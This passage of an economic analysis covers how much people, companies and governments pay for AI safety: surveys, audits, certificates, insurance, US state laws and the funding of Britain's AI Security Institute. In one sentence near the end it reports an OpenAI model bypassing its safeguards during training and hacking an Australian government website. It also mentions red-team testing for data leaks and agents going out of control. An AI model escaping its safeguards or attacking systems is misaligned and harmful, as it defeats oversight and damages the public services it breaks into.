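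None of these studies asked anyone to pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay for an AI agent, but among those who would pay, people with more trust did not offer significantly more. The estimates imply that if half of a group would pay a monthly fee, about 60 percent would pay in a group one unit higher on the trust measure. If labels raise trust, they could therefore bring in more customers without supporting a higher price. But this is only a correlation, and people who already like AI may be more willing both to trust it and to buy it.

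The labels also worked even though participants saw only a logo and a short description of the certification, with no evidence that the systems were safe. In a real market, services with a lax certificate might therefore sell almost as well as services with a strict one.

### Why privacy is a poor guide to protecting other people

Privacy is easy to sell because a customer who pays to keep strangers from reading their conversations gets the whole benefit. Safeguards against misuse mostly benefit people other than the buyer and seller, such as the hospital in the earlier bank example. A safeguard on a customer's own account restrains only that customer, so an honest user gains almost nothing from it, and a criminal would pay to have it removed.

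The two kinds of protection can conflict. Users in Zou's experiment most valued a guarantee against human review, but developers can use such review to investigate suspected misuse, so the guarantee could make other people less safe.

People may still place a high value on protecting others. If each of roughly 260 million American adults would pay $1 a month for a safeguard that covers the whole country, the safeguard would be worth about $3 billion a year to them. None of that value would show up in their subscription choices, though it might in a vote on a tax.

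Income could also affect demand for privacy differently from demand for protection against catastrophes. Someone who can't afford an AI assistant that keeps data private can avoid typing in anything sensitive, but nobody can avoid an AI-assisted pandemic that easily. Even a good estimate of the income elasticity for privacy would therefore be of little use in estimating the elasticity for protection against catastrophes.

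### The survey that would settle it

No published survey appears to have asked people how much they would accept in higher prices, higher taxes or slower progress to lower the risk of an AI accident or catastrophe. The amounts from Jones and from Growiec and Prettner are calculations, not survey responses, so there are no direct answers to compare by income.

A useful survey would state the risk reduction in numbers. It might describe a testing programme that lowers each American's chance of dying in an AI-related disaster over the next ten years from 4 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. A random half of the sample would see a reduction to 2 in 10,000 instead. If people would pay $100 a year for the smaller reduction, they should pay nearly $200 for the larger one. If both groups offer about the same amount, a common problem in surveys about risk, they are probably expressing support for AI safety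 in general. Paying $100 a year for the smaller reduction comes to $1,000 over the decade, which implies $10 million per statistical life, the value Jones assumed.

The survey would also ask each person to vote on one randomly assigned price, such as a yearly tax of $10, $50, $200 or $1,000. The price at which half of a group votes yes is that group's median willingness to pay. If the median were $100 among households earning $50,000 and $150 among those earning $100,000, the income elasticity would be about 0.58, and the share of income people would pay would fall from 0.20 to 0.15 percent.

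Slower progress could also cost people income. If a policy cut income growth from 2 to 1.5 percent a year, incomes after ten years would be about 5 percent lower than without it. Voters could weigh that loss against the stated reduction in risk.

Some of the payments in willingness-to-pay studies should be real. *PRISM-X* (2026) shows how to do this for a private service. Participants bid for weekly subscriptions to four AI assistants, knowing that the researchers would pick one assistant at random and sell them that subscription at cost if their bid for it was high enough. The researchers used examples with questions to check that participants understood the rules.

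Measuring willingness to pay for a public good requires a group decision. Researchers could give each participant $50 and let the group vote on whether everyone must give $20 of it to an AI testing laboratory. Contributions from a few thousand people would not measurably reduce national risk, so this vote could not replace the tax question. But if some participants cast the same vote without real money, comparing the two results would show how much people exaggerate their willingness to pay when the payment is hypothetical.

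The survey should also vary the type of harm. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilised them least, while risks to jobs and children mobilised them most. People can be unmoved by a message and still be willing to pay to reduce the risk it describes, so separate versions of the survey should measure willingness to pay for each type of harm. Other versions could compare a safeguard that protects only the person paying with one that protects only strangers.

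Isolating the effect of income would still be hard, because richer respondents also tend to be better educated and may use AI more. Giving some participants extra cash would not solve this, because the payment would be small and temporary, like the bonus in RAND's health experiment. Repeating the survey for years with the same wording would come closer to measuring what happens as a country grows richer, although people's knowledge and experience of AI would also change.

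## AI audits, certificates and insurance bought by companies

Individuals who pay for a safer AI service mostly protect themselves, whereas a company that buys an audit or a certificate usually wants to convince others, such as customers or insurers, that its AI is safe enough to rely on. The company's spending may therefore depend more on what those parties demand than on its own income.

### Why companies buy proof

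The best official evidence comes from Britain, where the technology ministry, DSIT, commissioned an economic analysis and a survey of 1,347 business leaders. According to DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), most buyers of AI assurance want to protect their reputation. Specialist suppliers sell mainly to financial services, life sciences and drug companies, where managing risk is already routine. Some managers in the self-driving vehicle industry knew about AI assurance because they already tested vehicles for safety. Banks and drug companies are both rich and heavily regulated, so this pattern doesn't show whether wealth or regulation creates the demand.

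Customers also ask for proof when a mistake would be very serious. British defence and security bodies want to check AI suppliers' claims, and often hire outsiders because they lack the staff to do it themselves, according to techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security*. Tight budgets are one of the limits on what they buy, so more funding would probably raise demand.

Liability gives companies another reason to buy audits, certificates and insurance. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to a customer its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The sum is trivial, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to 10,000 people, and paying each of them that amount would cost over C$8 million.

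DSIT cites a study by a group of British regulators in which buyers increasingly looked to the EU's AI Act and New York City's law on bias audits when choosing assurance products.

### From a customer's demand to a certificate

Suppose a company with 100 employees sells an AI agent for customer service. A bank is interested but prefers suppliers certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. The standard requires a company to have an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its systems, make people responsible for them and correct problems.

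The company first writes any policies it lacks and checks its own compliance. An outside certifier then reviews the documents and later uses interviews and records to check whether staff follow them. If the company passes, it gets a certificate that lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

Certifiers usually quote prices privately, but the rules for certifying companies to ISO/IEC 27001, an older information security standard, give a rough idea of how much work an audit takes. The 2015 edition set a starting point of 12 auditor days for an organisation of about 100 people and 18.5 days for one of about 1,000. At an assumed rate of $2,000 a day, the first audit would cost $24,000 for the smaller company and $37,000 for the larger. Ten times as many staff means only 54 percent more audit time, an elasticity of audit time to staff numbers of about 0.19. The company's own preparation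 may cost more than the audit.

A certificate's value to a company depends on its customers. Suppose a contract with a bank would bring the company a profit of $400,000, and the certificate raises its chance of winning the contract from 30 to 50 percent. The company should pay up to $80,000 in total for the certificate. With two such customers, it should pay up to $160,000. If customers stop asking for the certificate, the company should pay nothing for it, even if it has become richer.

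The ISO/IEC 42001 standard covers how a company manages AI, and the certifier doesn't have to test the company's models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate is evidence that the company has procedures for handling risk, but it doesn't establish how well any particular model resists misuse.

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, goes further by testing the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, introduced it in 2025 and ties it to insurance. Testers try to make an agent do things like leak data or take unauthorized actions, and repeat the tests regularly because agents change. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced in early 2026 that it had bought insurance for its agents based on these tests.

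Linking a certificate to insurance could improve the tests. An auditor earns the same fee whether or not the product later fails, while an insurer that relied on a careless test has to pay the claims. The incentive to test carefully is weaker if the organisation that runs the tests passes most of the risk on to other insurers.

### Insurance for AI failures

A traditional liability policy may cover harm from AI because nobody thought to exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover, and some now want to end it. Since January 2026, the American firm Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings, has offered insurers optional general liability clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. For policies that protect directors and professionals, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that would apply to almost any use of AI.

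Insurers worry more about many losses at once than about a single large one. House fires rarely coincide, so premiums from homeowners who don't have a fire can cover the claims of those who do. But if 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, one flaw could produce 10,000 claims in a week, and the insurer may have to pay nearly all of them.

Other insurers sell AI cover as a separate product. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays legal costs and damages if an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla first tests the system to determine how well it should perform. The policy may pay if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 percent to 85 percent, but it wouldn't necessarily cover an error made while accuracy was still 95 percent.

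| Product | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | the company's procedures for managing AI | proof that a given model is safe |
| AIUC-1 certificate | tests of a particular AI agent | failures that the tests did not anticipate |
| Performance insurance | losses when a system falls below an agreed standard | errors within that standard, and losses above the policy limit |
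| General liability policy with an AI exclusion | ordinary accidents | claims arising from generative AI |

Audits, certificates and insurance are not much use against a catastrophe. A company worth $50 million can lose at most $50 million, so it has little reason to insure against a disaster that would cost others $10 billion. A larger company has more to lose, which raises its demand for insurance, but it can also absorb more losses itself and may insure a smaller share of them.

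For the largest developers, the amount of cover insurers will sell may limit purchases more than income does. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the amount much lower. That year Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single lawsuit over pirated books.

### The size of the market

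DSIT's 2024 study estimated that 524 firms in Britain supplied AI assurance and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added (roughly, sales minus spending on other firms' goods and services). Only 84 of them specialised in assurance, and they contributed £0.36 billion. The others were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms such as consultancies, and 33 companies that use AI and do assurance in house.

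The £1 billion is a poor measure of what companies pay independent auditors. It includes advice and training as well as technical tests, and most of it comes from firms that also have other lines of business. It also measures British suppliers' output, so it can include exports and excludes what British companies buy abroad. When the study appeared, the UK had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance.

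DSIT expected the market to reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at roughly the rate of the previous five years. Less than a year later, the UK government raised its forecast to £18.8 billion, assuming that barriers to using AI come down. Starting from £1.01 billion, the first forecast implies growth of about 18 percent a year and the second about 30 percent.

Nobody seems to have measured the market since. techUK's *One year on*, which looks back at the government's 2025 roadmap for the industry, still quotes the figure for 2024. The number of specialist firms rose from 17 in a 2023 study to 84, but the studies may define a specialist differently. The roadmap gives another count, of 161 British assurance firms.

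The most useful comparison for the question of income is between assurance and the AI industry that needs it. According to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, the industry's value added rose from £3.7 billion in 2022 to £11.8 billion in 2024. If assurance grew by 18 percent a year over those two years, it would have gained about 40 percent while the industry's value added more than tripled, which is an elasticity of about 0.3. Assurance would therefore have shrunk relative to the industry.

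This calculation is only rough, because the two studies use different methods and the 18 percent is an average over a longer period. Assurance may also lag behind AI, because customers ask for proof only once they depend on a system. Still, the official figures do not support the idea that assurance's share of AI income is growing.

### What companies paid for before the law required it

Financial auditing is much older than AI auditing, and its history shows that voluntary demand can be widespread. The Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934 were the first federal laws to require audited accounts from companies that sell shares to the public. But 82 percent of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had auditors in 1926, and 94 percent did by 1934, according to George Benston's *The Value of the SEC's Accounting Disclosure Requirements* (1969).

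These companies bought audits because they needed money from outside investors. Investors who can't check a company's accounts pay less for its shares, so an honest company can gain by paying an outsider to check them. The exchange pressed companies to disclose more, and in 1933 it began requiring audits for new listings, so part of the later increase may not have been voluntary. The figures cover only listed companies, which were large and had many outside investors.

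Private American companies, most of which have no legal duty to buy an audit, provide a more recent test. *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Minnis, 2011) found that those with audited accounts paid interest rates about 0.69 percentage points lower. On a $10 million loan, that saves $69,000 a year, enough to pay for many small audits. Safer companies may be more likely to buy audits, so the audit may not account for the whole saving.

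AI companies have weaker reasons to buy assurance voluntarily, because many of the people a dangerous model could hurt are neither customers nor investors. The record of the 1920s suggests that companies will pay for AI assurance that protects customers and investors, but it gives much less reason to expect them to pay for audits that protect everyone else.

### How audit fees rise with the size of the client

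Since 2001, American listed companies have had to publish what they pay their auditors, so researchers know a great deal about these fees. A typical study fits the equation:

ln(fee) = a + b × ln(client's assets) + complexity + risk + features of the auditor

The coefficient b is the elasticity of the fee with respect to the client's size. In *Audit Fees* (2006), David Hay, Robert Knechel and Norman Wong combined the results of 147 analyses and found that size was the most important influence, often accounting for more than 70 percent of the variation in fees. Hay's 2013 update reached similar conclusions. Dan Simunic's 1980 study, the model for much of this research, scaled fees by the square root of assets, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. Most later estimates are between about 0.4 and 0.6.

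| Elasticity | Fee when the client doubles in size | Fee relative to size | Fee when the client grows tenfold | Fee relative to size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.32 times | 0.66 times | 2.5 times | 0.25 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 0.6 | 1.52 times | 0.76 times | 4.0 times | 0.40 times |

A company that doubles in size therefore pays about 40 percent more for its audit, and its fee as a share of assets falls by nearly 30 percent. The fall shown in the table is slightly too large, because b holds complexity constant, while a growing company usually adds subsidiaries and foreign offices, which raise the fee further.

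Auditors check samples of transactions, and a sample big enough for a million invoices is nearly big enough for two million, so the low elasticity doesn't mean that large companies care less about honest accounts. Testing an AI model has similar economies of scale, although wider use may justify more thorough testing.

A change in the law can affect audit fees more than differences in company size do. From late 2004, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required larger listed companies to have auditors examine their internal controls as well as their accounts. *SOX Section 404 Material Weakness Disclosures and Audit Fees* (Kannan Raghunandan and Dasaratha Rama, 2006) found that average fees at 660 manufacturers were 86 percent higher in 2004 than in 2003. If the elasticity of fees with respect to company size is 0.5, a company would have to grow to about three and a half times its size for its fees to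 rise that much. Some of the 2004 increase reflected one-time costs.

### A legal duty that begins at $500 million

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI. The requirement covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, such a company must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies with the law and to assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have similar laws on advanced AI, but neither requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

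The threshold crudely ties safety spending to income. Suppose an audit costs $2 million for a developer just above the threshold, and the fee rises with the square root of revenue, roughly as financial audit fees rise with the square root of assets.

| Revenue | Required audit spending | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $499 million | 0 | 0% |
| $501 million | $2 million | 0.4% |
| $5 billion | $6.3 million | 0.13% |
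| $50 billion | $20 million | 0.04% |

A company's spending on audits jumps when its revenue reaches $500 million, then falls as a share of revenue. Across the industry, that share could rise for a while as more developers reach the threshold. A developer below the threshold would have no duty to buy an audit, even if its model were dangerous.

The penalty may also be too small to matter to the biggest developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the example above, a first fine would cost less than the audit. Bad publicity and lost customers would probably worry these companies more than the fine.

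New York City's law on hiring software shows how little a weak legal duty can achieve. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose staff have had to publish a yearly independent bias audit or face fines of up to $1,500 per violation. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and co-authors checked 391 employers and found only 18 that had posted an audit. Some of the rest may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially helps make the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. But many of these employers could easily have afforded an audit.

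### California's auditors and the White House accord

California has started by regulating AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public registry of them by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law, but the law does not require anyone to buy an audit. A companion law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary scheme for organisations that assess AI systems (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

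The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis from July, lists several bills that lost an audit requirement before they passed. Industry groups had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards and resources. They had a point, but few people will train as AI auditors until someone has to hire them. A registry could help break this deadlock. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she sees the laws as a first step towards more required audits. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement.

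The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

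Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will instead meet to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the document fits on one page and that Trump called the approach "self-policing."

Illinois sets a date and minimum content for each audit and can fine a developer that ignores the law. A signatory to the accord may still keep its promise if it hires a lenient auditor for a quick review. But the accord takes effect sooner and covers some of the world's most important developers. Even without legal force, the accord could influence spending if large customers start asking whether a supplier has had the external audit.

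No published data appear to link companies' spending on AI assurance to their revenue, so the income elasticity of that spending is unknown. Indirect evidence suggests that customers, investors and enforced laws determine whether a company buys an audit. Among companies that do, larger ones seem to pay more, but less than in proportion to their size.

### Whether audits paid for by the audited inform anyone

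An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports Brundage and colleagues' worry about auditors who compete for contracts. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and co-authors, 2013) studied 473 factories. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, while independent measurements at the same factories were often well above it.

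For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements as a check. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the factory's control over payment. But it does show that changing the rules for auditors can make nearly worthless audits informative.

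The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before final passage, lets the developer choose and pay the auditor but forbids payments that depend on the result. It also bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from judging their own work and from assigning anyone who, while employed by the company in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit. It specifies that a reasonable fee is not in itself a conflict of interest.

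Under these rules, auditors still want to be hired again. Suppose an auditor makes $400,000 a year in profit from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for ten years. An unwelcome report puts $4 million at risk, even though no payment formally depends on the findings. The problem may be worse in AI than in accounting, because few developers are large enough to need these audits, and losing one could ruin a specialist firm.

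An honest auditor can also report on the wrong thing. Under the Illinois bill, the developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how well its internal controls work. A developer with a weak but complete framework might pass more easily than one that missed some of its own ambitious goals. Accountants learned a similar lesson in 1938, when the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have invented about $19 million of its assets. Its auditors had followed the usual practice of the time, which didn't require them to inspect the stock in the warehouses.

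Audits that companies buy for themselves can still be informative. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits*, studied what happened when Britain stopped requiring many private companies to be audited. Companies that kept buying audits received better credit ratings afterwards, while those that stopped received worse ones. Lenders could now learn something from a company's choice to pay for an audit, which they could not do when every company had to buy one. An AI developer that submits to a demanding audit before the law requires it may gain customers' trust in the same way, if customers can tell a demanding audit from an easy one.

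People outside the company learn what an audit found only if the company publishes the results. The Illinois bill gives a developer 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the auditor's report. The developer may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the company a report, which must also describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor couldn't assess.

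A common fund like the one in Gujarat would address the conflict more directly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a proposal from Anthropic for government or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. If developers paid into the fund in proportion to revenue, spending on audits would grow as fast as the industry's revenue, whereas fees negotiated by each company would probably grow more slowly.

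## Britain's AI Security Institute and other public funding

A common fund would let AI developers pay for testing without choosing their own examiners. Funding tests through taxes can also prevent developers from choosing who examines them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the technology ministry DSIT, tests advanced models at public expense, so a developer that dislikes the results can't take away its funding by hiring another tester. That funding depends on ministers and, indirectly, on voters.

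### How the institute's funding has changed

In April 2023, the British government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. The taskforce was meant to build British AI capability as well as make AI safer. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. When the government launched the institute, it promised to fund it at the taskforce's 2024/25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

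The next settlement roughly kept that promise. DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and a total of £240 million over the following four years, or £60 million a year. A column in Mint mentions both the £240 million and a yearly budget of about £66 million, but the £66 million is for 2025/26 only and the £240 million is for the four years after it.

| Organisation | 2025/26 | 2029/30 | Change |
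|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £66 million | £60 million | −9% |
| UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder | £8,811 million | £9,986 million | +13% |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for high-risk research | £184 million | £400 million | +117% |

DSIT said the institute's budget line was enough "to maintain current operations". At 2.5 percent annual inflation, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £54 million bought in 2025/26. Britain expected its economy to grow over those years, and DSIT's overall research budget was due to rise in real terms, so the plan reduced the institute's share of both. Other public bodies also fund this work. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for example, set up a £59 million programme on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees.

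The plan changed after a year. On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That raises the four-year total to £360 million if the institute spends all of it by 2029/30. The Treasury did not give a period for the money, although it did for some other items, such as £23 million over three years for research on AI's economic effects. Spread evenly over the last three years of the settlement, the £120 million would raise the yearly budget by £40 million to £100 million. If the institute spent it all in one year, that year's budget would triple and then return to £60 million.

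### Testing, biosecurity and cyber defence

The Treasury announced the institute's money as part of a larger security package, which techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts at more than £415 million.

| Item | New money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | testing AI models, research and technical standards |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats (£100 million), and surveillance and medical countermeasures (£65 million) |
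| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | finding weaknesses in computer systems across the economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents that defend against cyberattacks |

Only the institute's £120 million, or 29 percent of the total, pays for finding out whether AI models are dangerous. The other items would reduce the damage if someone misused a model, but much of this spending would be worthwhile even without AI, since new diseases also arise naturally and criminals can break into computers without AI. The full £415 million therefore overstates Britain's spending on AI safety.

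Professional Security (2026) reports that the Budget also set aside £40 million for an item closer to AI safety, a National Agentic Security Unit that will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go out of control. The Budget's £154 million for cyber defences may overlap with the two cyber items in the table.

OpenAI and Anthropic are giving the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is paying. The laboratory is separate from the institute, but the same government tests these companies' models. If the government comes to rely on their credits, ministers may be more reluctant to publish an unwelcome test result.

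### How far this is from 1 percent of GDP

British public debt is about £3 trillion (Cyprus Mail, *Chancellor offers billions of pounds of help for households*, 2026). In September, the Chancellor, John Healey, put it at almost 100 percent of GDP (*Chancellor John Healey's Growth Speech 2026*). GDP is therefore a little over £3 trillion, and the benchmark of 1 percent of GDP from Charles Jones's estimate for AI extinction risk is about £30 billion.

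| Spending | Amount per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 2025/26 | £66 million | 0.002% |
| The institute with the new money spread over three years | £100 million | 0.003% |
| The whole £415 million, if spent in one year | £415 million | 0.014% |
| Jones's benchmark | £30 billion | 1% |

Even with the new money, the institute would need 300 times its budget to reach the benchmark. But Jones's figure covers everything a society might give up for safety, including slower growth, while the institute's budget covers one kind of work, so the gap doesn't prove that Britain spends too little.

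The British government's value for preventing a death, about £2 million, gives a more practical test. At that value, a budget of £100 million a year is worthwhile if it prevents 50 deaths a year on average, which means lowering each Briton's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 1.4 million. Testing could plausibly achieve that if it even slightly reduces the chance of a major disaster. A budget of £30 billion a year is much harder to justify, because it would have to prevent 15,000 deaths a year, lowering each person's risk by about 1 in 4,600.

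### Whether richer countries spend more

Income per person is more than 50% higher in the United States than in Britain, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation gets only $10 million a year, according to Mint. That is less than the $14.2 million that the US transport department considers worth spending to prevent a single death. The small budget counts against the idea that public spending on AI safety is a luxury, since the American government should then devote a larger share of national income to it than the British government does.

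Canada launched its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and Australia committed A$29.9 million to one in late 2025. Singapore's grew out of a research centre on digital trust, which began in 2022 with S$50 million. The table uses rounded figures for GDP, population and exchange rates, and spreads Australia's money over an assumed four years and Singapore's over an assumed five.

| Country | Income per person | Yearly funding | Funding per person | Share of GDP |
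|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $98,000 | $8 million | $1.30 | 0.0013% |
| United States | $91,000 | $10 million | $0.03 | 0.00003% |
| Australia | $69,000 | $5 million | $0.18 | 0.0003% |
| Britain, 2025/26 | $58,000 | $88 million | $1.27 | 0.0022% |
| Canada | $55,000 | $7 million | $0.17 | 0.0003% |

Of the two richest countries in the table, Singapore spends about as much per person as Britain, and the United States spends the least of all. Canada and Britain have similar incomes, but Britain spends about seven times as much per person. Nothing in the table suggests that income explains much of the difference in spending per person, but five countries are too few to estimate an elasticity, and Singapore's figure is probably too high because its centre also works on topics other than AI safety.

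Britain spends more than 40 times as much per person as the United States and nearly 70 times as large a share of GDP. If income alone explained the gap, the income elasticity would be about −8, and a country 10 percent richer would spend less than half as much per person. That is implausible, so other differences between the two countries must matter far more than income.

Population size is one such difference, because testing a model costs about the same whether the results protect 69 million people or 342 million. A large country can therefore spend less per person and get the same protection. But an American institute with Britain's budget would cost 26 cents per person, about nine times the actual figure. The United States also tests AI elsewhere in government, for example in national laboratories and defence agencies, which the $10 million excludes. For the United States to match Britain's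 spending as a share of GDP, this other spending would have to be about $670 million a year.

The United States may also benefit from British work. The institute tests models made by American companies, and when a developer fixes a flaw that British testers found, American users are safer too. Such free riding would lower spending in any country, rich or poor, that expects another to do the testing.

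The remaining institutes are harder to compare. The EU's AI Office evaluates models, but it also enforces the AI Act and promotes the use of AI, so its full budget would overstate its spending on safety. Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency and South Korea's is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, and each shares some staff and buildings with its parent agency. A proper comparison would require each government to report spending on model testing separately from spending on regulation and industrial support.

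### What moved British spending

The outlook for British national income gave little reason to spend more in October 2026. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, had cut its growth forecast for 2027 from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, and the Chancellor's margin for meeting his main fiscal target had shrunk from £24 billion to £15 billion. The OBR also expected living standards to fall before they recovered, which one of its senior officials called "a pretty grim picture" (Eastern Eye's *Healey unveils budget with cost-of-living support and tax rises*).

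An income elasticity calculated from the institute's budget would be meaningless. Under the 2025 plan, funding was to fall while the economy grew, which gives a negative elasticity. If the new money brings funding to £100 million in 2027/28, the budget will have risen by 52 percent in two years while real GDP grew by about 2 percent, which gives an elasticity above 20.

Accidents are a better explanation. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the new spending to growing concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused security incidents during testing. In an incident that became public in September, one OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website with health statistics. The £40 million unit for rogue agents fits this explanation best, because it responds to that kind of event. London's smog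 of 1952 similarly prompted air pollution law, although Parliament took more than three years to act.

On 22 October, two days before the Treasury announced its package, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. According to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*, 32 British government services went temporarily offline. The well-publicised shutdowns may have helped ministers to justify the spending, but they are unlikely to have caused it, because officials usually negotiate Budget measures over weeks or months.

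Some of the spending was also under way before the summer. The National Cyber Security Centre announced the Cyber Shield in May 2026, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). In its pre-Budget submission, techUK had asked for more money for the AI Security Institute. techUK values the institute partly as a source of British influence abroad, and the companies it represents may gain if customers trust AI more.

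The change of government also makes it harder to tell whether the incidents affected the institute's funding. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, the same summer as the incidents, and promised a bigger role for the state in the economy. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the BBC that the main political divide was between being "passive in the face of AI" and actively shaping it. A government with these views might have given the institute more money even without the incidents, and one Budget isn't enough to separate the two effects.

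Industrial strategy has influenced the institute's funding from the start. The 2023 taskforce was partly about British capability, and the £240 million settlement was 12 percent of a £2 billion allocation for the government's plan to develop and use more AI (Civil Service World's *Spending Review*). In October 2026 the Treasury again presented security as a condition for growth, alongside new money for British AI companies and chip design. This link to growth helps the institute when ministers think testing encourages people to use AI, but it could hurt the institute if test results ever give a reason to delay a product they want.

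The sums are so small that a minister who cares about AI safety can find the money even when the economy is weak. The October Budget gave £2.6 billion to help households with their energy bills, more than 20 times the institute's new money. Income would become a real constraint if spending reached 1 percent of GDP, twice the Chancellor's entire fiscal margin.

### A minister's case for spending more

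Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and former economics professor, made an unusually detailed economic case for such spending in May 2026. In his lecture, published by the Australian Treasury as *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the chance of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability, A, such as more powerful and autonomous AI, and falls with the stock of defensive capacity, D, which includes safety research, testing and monitoring. A government can therefore reduce the risk by slowing the growth of A or speeding up the growth of D.

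Leigh argues that the benefit of safety work to society exceeds the benefit to whoever pays for it, partly because companies and countries can free-ride on each other. Fewer than 1 in 100 people live in Britain, for example, so if British testing lowers everyone's risk equally, more than 99 percent of the benefit goes to foreigners. He also gives other reasons why societies spend too little:

- People who are not yet born would gain the most from avoiding extinction, but they can't vote or pay.
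- Nobody has a long record of disasters from which to estimate the danger, so officials may underestimate it.
- Successful prevention is invisible, so politicians get little credit for it.

The October Budget illustrates that last problem. About 20 million households will notice the £100 they each get from the energy package. The institute's extra £120 million costs about £1.70 per Briton, and if it prevents harm, voters will have nothing to notice. Leigh adds that individual voters have little reason to study remote dangers, since one vote has almost no influence on them.

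Incidents reduce this problem for a while because they make the danger visible, but Leigh's account of pandemics gives a reason to doubt that the effect lasts. Governments had warning from SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika, yet many rich countries that could afford to prepare entered 2020 without enough protective equipment or testing capacity. If AI funding follows the same pattern, the institute's budget will rise after each incident and then gradually shrink relative to GDP, as DSIT had planned in 2025.

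The lecture makes a stronger case for more government spending than for any particular amount. Leigh cites Jones's original figures, which have the units problem described earlier, and he doesn't propose a budget for Australia. He suggests that a country of its size should specialise, for example in cyber or biological risks, and share results through the international network of AI safety institutes. That would avoid duplicated work, but a country that relies on the network also has an easy excuse to contribute little.

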